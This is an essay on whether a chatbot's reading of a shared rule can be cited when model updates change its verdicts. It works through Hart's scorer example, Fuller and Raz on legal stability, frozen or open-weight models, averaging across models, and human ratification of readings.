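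Suppose some neighbours share a garden with a written rule, "No vehicles", and a child wants to drive an electric toy car there. The neighbours disagree about whether the toy is a vehicle, so they ask a chatbot. In March it answers that the rule permits the car, and the child's parents buy one. When the neighbours ask the same question in June, after an update, it answers that the rule forbids the car.

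The argument that the neighbours never had a citable reading goes like this:

1. A reading of a shared rule is citable only if people can identify it, retrieve it and check it, and if it is the same for everyone who consults the source.
2. A provider can change a model's verdict without telling anyone.
3. Outsiders can't rerun a closed model after its provider retires it.
4. So "the AI says the rule means X" doesn't name a fixed reading, and nobody can cite it as one.

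The two factual premises are well supported. Anthropic announced no change that would explain Claude Opus 5's five neutral days in September 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun o1-mini, though the retired Claude Opus 3 is still available on request. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) calls this the versioning problem and says that research on a retired model "expires" with it. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) used only downloadable models for the same reason.

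The definition in the first premise is easier to dispute, because "the same for everyone" may seem too strict. It requires only that everyone who looks up a reading finds the same text. A published opinion meets this requirement, even though judges disagree and two lawyers can read one opinion differently. A chatbot can fail it without any update. GPT-4o contradicted itself on many of the hard appeals cases, so two neighbours who asked it about a close case on the same evening could get different readings. The argument would therefore hold even if companies stopped updating their models.

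However, its conclusion applies only to citing "the AI says" without a version, date or prompt. A citation that included those details might be better.

### Hart's scorer

The toy car comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he uses a game to test the view that the law is whatever the courts say it is. Players without a scorer keep the score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and mostly agree. If they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, disputes end sooner, but the scoring rule stays the same and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the ruling counts.

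Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. No ruling in this game can be wrong, and players who state the score themselves are only predicting what the scorer will say.

If the garden rule has a meaning apart from the chatbot and settles whether the toy car is allowed, at least one of the answers from March and June is wrong, because neither the garden nor the car has changed. But Hart chose the toy car as a case the rule may not settle. People who ban vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have thought about toys, so someone has to decide how much quiet to give up for the children. Hart calls this feature of rules open texture. In such a case both answers may be defensible, and the update may have replaced one reasonable choice with another. Contrary answers about a real car would show that at least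 one version made a mistake.

If the rule is instead whatever the chatbot says, the company changed the rule when it updated the chatbot in June. Its engineers didn't know about the garden and may have been trying to make replies shorter. The parents couldn't object that the new answer was wrong, because the answer would be the rule. Hart quotes Bishop Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret the laws is the real lawgiver, which here would be the company.

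This second view is very hard to accept for moral questions, because it would mean that OpenAI could make it right or wrong to lie to a brother-in-law by replacing GPT-6 Luna.

The neighbours could also use the chatbot as an ordinary scorer, agreeing that its first answer ends the dispute even though it might be mistaken. The March answer would still stand in June, provided they had written it down, because they agreed to follow that answer and not the chatbot's current output. This is a sensible way to end a quarrel over one toy car, but it gives them little guidance about a mobility scooter.

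Hart thinks a game can survive some bad rulings, but that if they become frequent and the players accept them, the game becomes one of scorer's discretion. How close a chatbot comes to this depends on the question. GPT-4o never endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge, in any wording, and the chatbots that scored presidential actions for a month seldom switched between approval and disapproval. Verdicts change mostly in close cases, which are also where people most want an interpreter.

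Judges also have to make choices in close cases. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* points out that Hart accepts this and denies only that it turns judging into scorer's discretion. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart described discretion in a 1956 essay as a reasoned, constrained way of deciding, between arbitrary choice and the application of a fixed rule. A model that permits the toy car in 70% of conversations and forbids it in 30% doesn't fit that description well, because chance decides which reply the neighbours get, even if each reply contains good reasons.

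### Rules that change too often to follow

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) devotes a section of *The Morality of Law* to the constancy of law through time. He also tells of an inept king, Rex, who fails to make law in eight ways. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) summarizes them. One is to change the rules so often that "the subject cannot orient his action by them". Others are to keep rules from the people they bind, to abuse retroactive rules, and to administer rules differently from how they were announced.

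If the chatbot's verdict is the garden's rule, the June update repeats several of Rex's failures. Nobody told the neighbours about the change, and the parents had bought the car under the old rule. If the written rule is the real one, the problem is that the same words are now administered differently.

Hart and Fuller would probably disagree about whether the neighbours still have a rule. For Hart, whether something is law depends on the tests that people in the system accept for recognizing it, so neighbours who accepted every update would still have a rule, though a strange one. According to Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024), Fuller thinks each of Rex's failures reveals a feature that laws must have, so neighbours whose rule changed often enough would have no rule.

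Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, argued in his 1977 essay "The Rule of Law and its Virtue" that laws should be stable because people need to know them for long-term plans as well as for today's decisions, and if laws change often, people will worry that they have changed since they last checked. Kristjánsson's *The Governing Idea of the Rule of Law* also includes stability in its common core of requirements, but only requires laws to be "reasonably" stable. Legislatures change tax law every year, and people cope because they can read the new text and see when it takes effect. The first GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT lasted three weeks, and no text lists the moral questions on which its successor differs from it.

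These standards apply to people who hold power over others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* describes the basic requirement as exercising authority within established public norms, not arbitrarily. A tenant whose landlord enforces a chatbot's reading of the lease therefore has a far stronger complaint when an update changes that reading than someone who asked the chatbot for advice about a quarrel. The person seeking advice can ignore the reply, so an update does them much less harm.

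### Courts and dictionaries change too

One objection is that the sources people already cite also change. In 1986 the US Supreme Court upheld a state law against gay sex in *Bowers v. Hardwick*, and in 2003 it overruled that decision in *Lawrence v. Texas*. Publishers revise their dictionaries. Courts also apply standards that people couldn't have known exactly in advance. Hart's example is the duty to take reasonable care, where people may learn what the duty required only from a court, after the event. If none of this stops lawyers from citing courts, it seems unfair to hold updates against models. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite an article by Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor which argues that machine learning could reduce inconsistencies in human judgment.

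But anyone can still read both *Bowers* and *Lawrence*. In *Lawrence*, the Court named the earlier case and explained why it rejected it, so a reader can tell which interpretation applied in 1995 and why it no longer does. Old editions of a dictionary stay in libraries, where a judge can look up what a word meant when an insurer wrote a policy. When a company replaces a closed model, it doesn't publish a list of the verdicts that changed, and outsiders soon lose access to the old version.

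Models give reasons for their verdicts, and in the appeals cases even their contradictory answers contained sound analysis. But those reasons support one verdict or the other and don't explain why the verdict changed. A court's reasons also become precedent for its later cases, while the chatbot normally answers each neighbour without access to what it told the last one.

Scholars disagree about whether it matters how a persuasive judicial opinion was produced. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has asked Claude to write opinions from entire case files, and he thinks the results read well enough to take seriously. Eugene Volokh argued in a 2019 article for treating human and machine judges as equivalent. Grimmelmann and colleagues object that people accept judges' rulings because an opinion normally shows that someone worked from the legal sources to the conclusion. A model can write the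 opinion without doing that work, so good legal prose no longer proves that anyone did it. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, whom they cite, go further and argue that people who judge should be open to judgment themselves, which a machine is not.

Grimmelmann and colleagues identify four kinds of justification for machine interpreters: the huge amount of text in the training data, tests of the output against other methods, the output's persuasiveness, and its predictability. Updates directly undermine the appeal to predictability. They also weaken the appeal to tests, because a test of the March version doesn't establish that the June version is as good. The other two justifications depend on other considerations. Miller lists predictability, fair notice and stability among the motives for textualism, the approach that interprets laws by their wording, so textualists have particular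 reason to worry about drift.

### Citing a dated answer or a frozen model

A defender can reply that people can cite a particular answer, with its date and prompt, rather than "the AI". Newsom did this when he printed 30 answers.

Michaelov and colleagues think a closed model is good enough for an existence proof, which shows that something happened at least once, and for producing candidate solutions that people can verify by other means. They think it is not good enough, in practice, for claims about how the model generally behaves. A saved reply can show that a chatbot once read "No vehicles" as permitting a toy car. It can also contain an argument about toys and noise, which the neighbours can assess without trusting the chatbot. It doesn't establish how the chatbot generally reads the rule, since a neighbour who wanted the toy banned might have kept asking until the tenth reply agreed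 and saved only that one.

Freezing the model answers more of the objection. Dated snapshots are meant to keep a model fixed, but GPT-4o's answers to trolley problems shifted within nine days under the same identifier. Outsiders couldn't tell which part of the product had caused the shift, an example of what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem.

A model with open weights avoids this problem. Anyone who runs it can also see the probability it gives each possible next word, which a fully closed chatbot doesn't show. If the model replies in one word with no reasoning stage, the neighbours can read the probability of "yes" directly, say 0.7, instead of estimating it by asking the question hundreds of times.

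The neighbours still have to turn 0.7 into a ruling. They might adopt whichever answer is likelier, or require at least 0.9 before they ban anything. They also need to fix the prompt, since a verdict can depend on the wording, as GPT-4o's did on the trolley problem. A fully specified reading therefore consists of the weights, the software and settings, the exact question and a method for combining the answers. Everyone who used the same specification would get nearly the same result. But whoever wrote the question would have much of the power to interpret the shared rule, so the neighbours would need to agree on the wording before they saw any answers.

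Some people who study these models would not accept even that. Purushothama and colleagues strongly caution judges against asking a model directly to settle a question of ordinary meaning, and Catanzaro rejects machine interpretation no matter how repeatable it is.

### Averaging many models

One company's update matters less if people consult many models and use the average. Suppose an update typically moves a model's share of yes answers by σ points, in either direction. With n models, the average typically moves by

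σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between the models' shifts. Take σ as 15 points and n as 10. If the shifts are unrelated, the average moves by about 5 points. If ρ is 0.3, it moves by about 9, and even an unlimited number of models wouldn't bring this below about 8. (The values are invented, and nobody seems to have measured ρ for moral verdicts.)

Models share much of their training data, so ρ is probably above zero. Averaging should still reduce the effect of accidents at a single company, such as Opus 5's neutral days.

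A steadier average isn't necessarily more accurate, for the same reason that chatbots that agree aren't necessarily right. The average is also least useful in close cases, when the neighbours most need it. If 52% of answers permit the toy car, a 3-point shift can reverse the majority. The panel also changes as companies retire models, so a citation would need to list every model and version. If half of the models are closed, then within a few years outsiders will be unable to recalculate the figure.

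### When the new verdict is better

Updates often improve models, and familiarity with a wrong answer is not a good reason to keep it. Munger (2026) writes that people should immediately adopt a better cooking technique or a better procedure for removing an appendix, and asks whether the same is true of law. The University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, an article in favour of using models to interpret contracts, criticises dictionaries for going out of date and precedents for lagging behind society. On this view, the June answer may be the right one, and requiring the model to keep its earlier answer would preserve a mistake.

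The newer model may be better, but the neighbours can't tell that from the two answers alone. Suppose the rule does settle whether the toy car is allowed, and the share of answers that permit it falls from 70% to 55%. The model's error rate has then risen from 30% to 45% if the rule permits the car, but fallen from 70% to 55% if the rule forbids it. The neighbours need an independent view of the rule to know whether the model got better or worse. Surgeons have an independent check on appendectomies because they can count how many patients recover.

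Even a real correction needs to be announced. When the Supreme Court declared in *Lawrence* that *Bowers* had been wrong from the start, everyone could see that the law had changed. The parents in the garden might accept that a toy car is a vehicle and still reasonably complain that they couldn't have found out before they bought one.

### Fixed errors or a moving target

The neighbours can freeze the model and keep its mistakes, or let the company update it and lose their fixed reading of the rules.

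Hart's discussion of formalism supports the worry about freezing. A legal system can give a word the same meaning in every case by treating some features of the clear examples as decisive, whatever the consequences. This makes the law more predictable but settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The system must then apply the word to cases that any sensible person would leave out. Andrei Marmor's *The Rule of Law and its Limits* likewise argues that a society can take the rule of law too far.

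A frozen model is less rigid than a frozen definition because it has no fixed list of features. The neighbours can describe to it a delivery robot that didn't exist when the company trained it. But the model's knowledge and the weight it gives to different considerations are frozen. If quiet machines became common and people stopped minding them, the old model would still weigh noise as people did when its training data ended, unless someone told it otherwise.

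Freezing a model lets its users build up knowledge of its errors. If the neighbours discover that their frozen model wrongly treats wheelchairs as vehicles, they can write that down as an exception, and the note stays useful. If the model changes every few weeks, the next version may no longer make that mistake and may make others that nobody has found.

Hart answers that every legal system compromises between two needs. People need rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and officials need to leave some questions open until a real case shows what is at stake. The right balance depends on the rule. It hardly matters which side of the road people drive on, so that rule needs to be little more than fixed and easy to identify. For a rule that requires reasonable care, answering unforeseen cases well matters more than keeping the rule fixed.

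The neighbours could likewise treat models as editions. They would keep one open-weight model for two years, then compare it with a newer one on a public list of questions before switching. Acts from before the switch would fall under the old edition.

Suppose the list has 1,000 yes-or-no questions that the rules settle. The old model gets 60 wrong and the new one 40. The new model corrects 45 of the old errors and makes 25 new ones, so both models get the same 15 questions wrong. The neighbours then review only the 70 questions where the verdict changed. If they judge all of these correctly, they can keep the 45 corrections and reject the 25 new errors, which leaves 15 errors instead of 40. The review misses those 15 because the two models agree on them.

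### What each remedy provides

The table compares the main remedies by the requirement each one meets.

| Remedy | Identify the reading | Retrieve it | Check it | Same for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version number and date | Partly, since other parts of the product can change | No | No | No |
| Weights archived by the developer | No | Only if the developer grants access | Only if the developer grants access | No |
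| Open weights, with the prompt and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly, with an agreed way to combine answers |
| Published differences in verdicts | For the listed questions | For the listed questions | While both versions are available | For the listed questions |
| Notice with reasons | Shows when it may have changed | No | Partly | No |
| Human ratification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Reporting a model's version takes almost no effort, and Michaelov and colleagues recommend that authors give at least the approximate version and the date, mainly so that readers can tell when they should definitely not assume the same behaviour. For closed models, they want providers to let users choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give assurances that they will do both. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights falls short of this because it doesn't include general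 access. Even open weights can disappear from the site that hosts them, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to store their own copy if they have the resources.

Companies would help users of closed products most by publishing how verdicts differ between versions. A company could ask the old and new versions the same few hundred contested questions, many times each, and release the shares of yes, no and refusal. OpenAI already does something like this for health. The list would need some questions that the company doesn't see in advance, because training on cases close to a test can improve the results without changing much else.

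Model updates would come closest to what courts do if developers announced changes and gave reasons for them, but developers can do only part of this. They can announce a date and describe their aims, but they often can't explain why a particular verdict changed, since they may not know that it did.

Human ratification is the only remedy in the table that meets every requirement without depending on the model. The neighbours would elect a committee, which could ask any chatbot for arguments, hear from the parents and the people who want quiet, and then adopt a dated, written reading with reasons. Hart describes legislatures doing something similar when they set a vague standard, such as a fair rate, and have an agency work out the details after an inquiry. Human involvement is also consistent with the rule of law. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* endorses Raz's point that human beings have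 to govern us, since they make and apply the law.

Ratification is slow, and it works only if the committee does some thinking. If its members sign whatever the chatbot writes, they have a fixed text without the reasoning meant to support it. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite Bridget Dooling's argument that a "duty to reason" limits how far officials can delegate their reasoning, whether to a machine or to another person. A committee that reasons for itself can change chatbots freely, because the neighbours will cite its minutes rather than the chatbot's answers.
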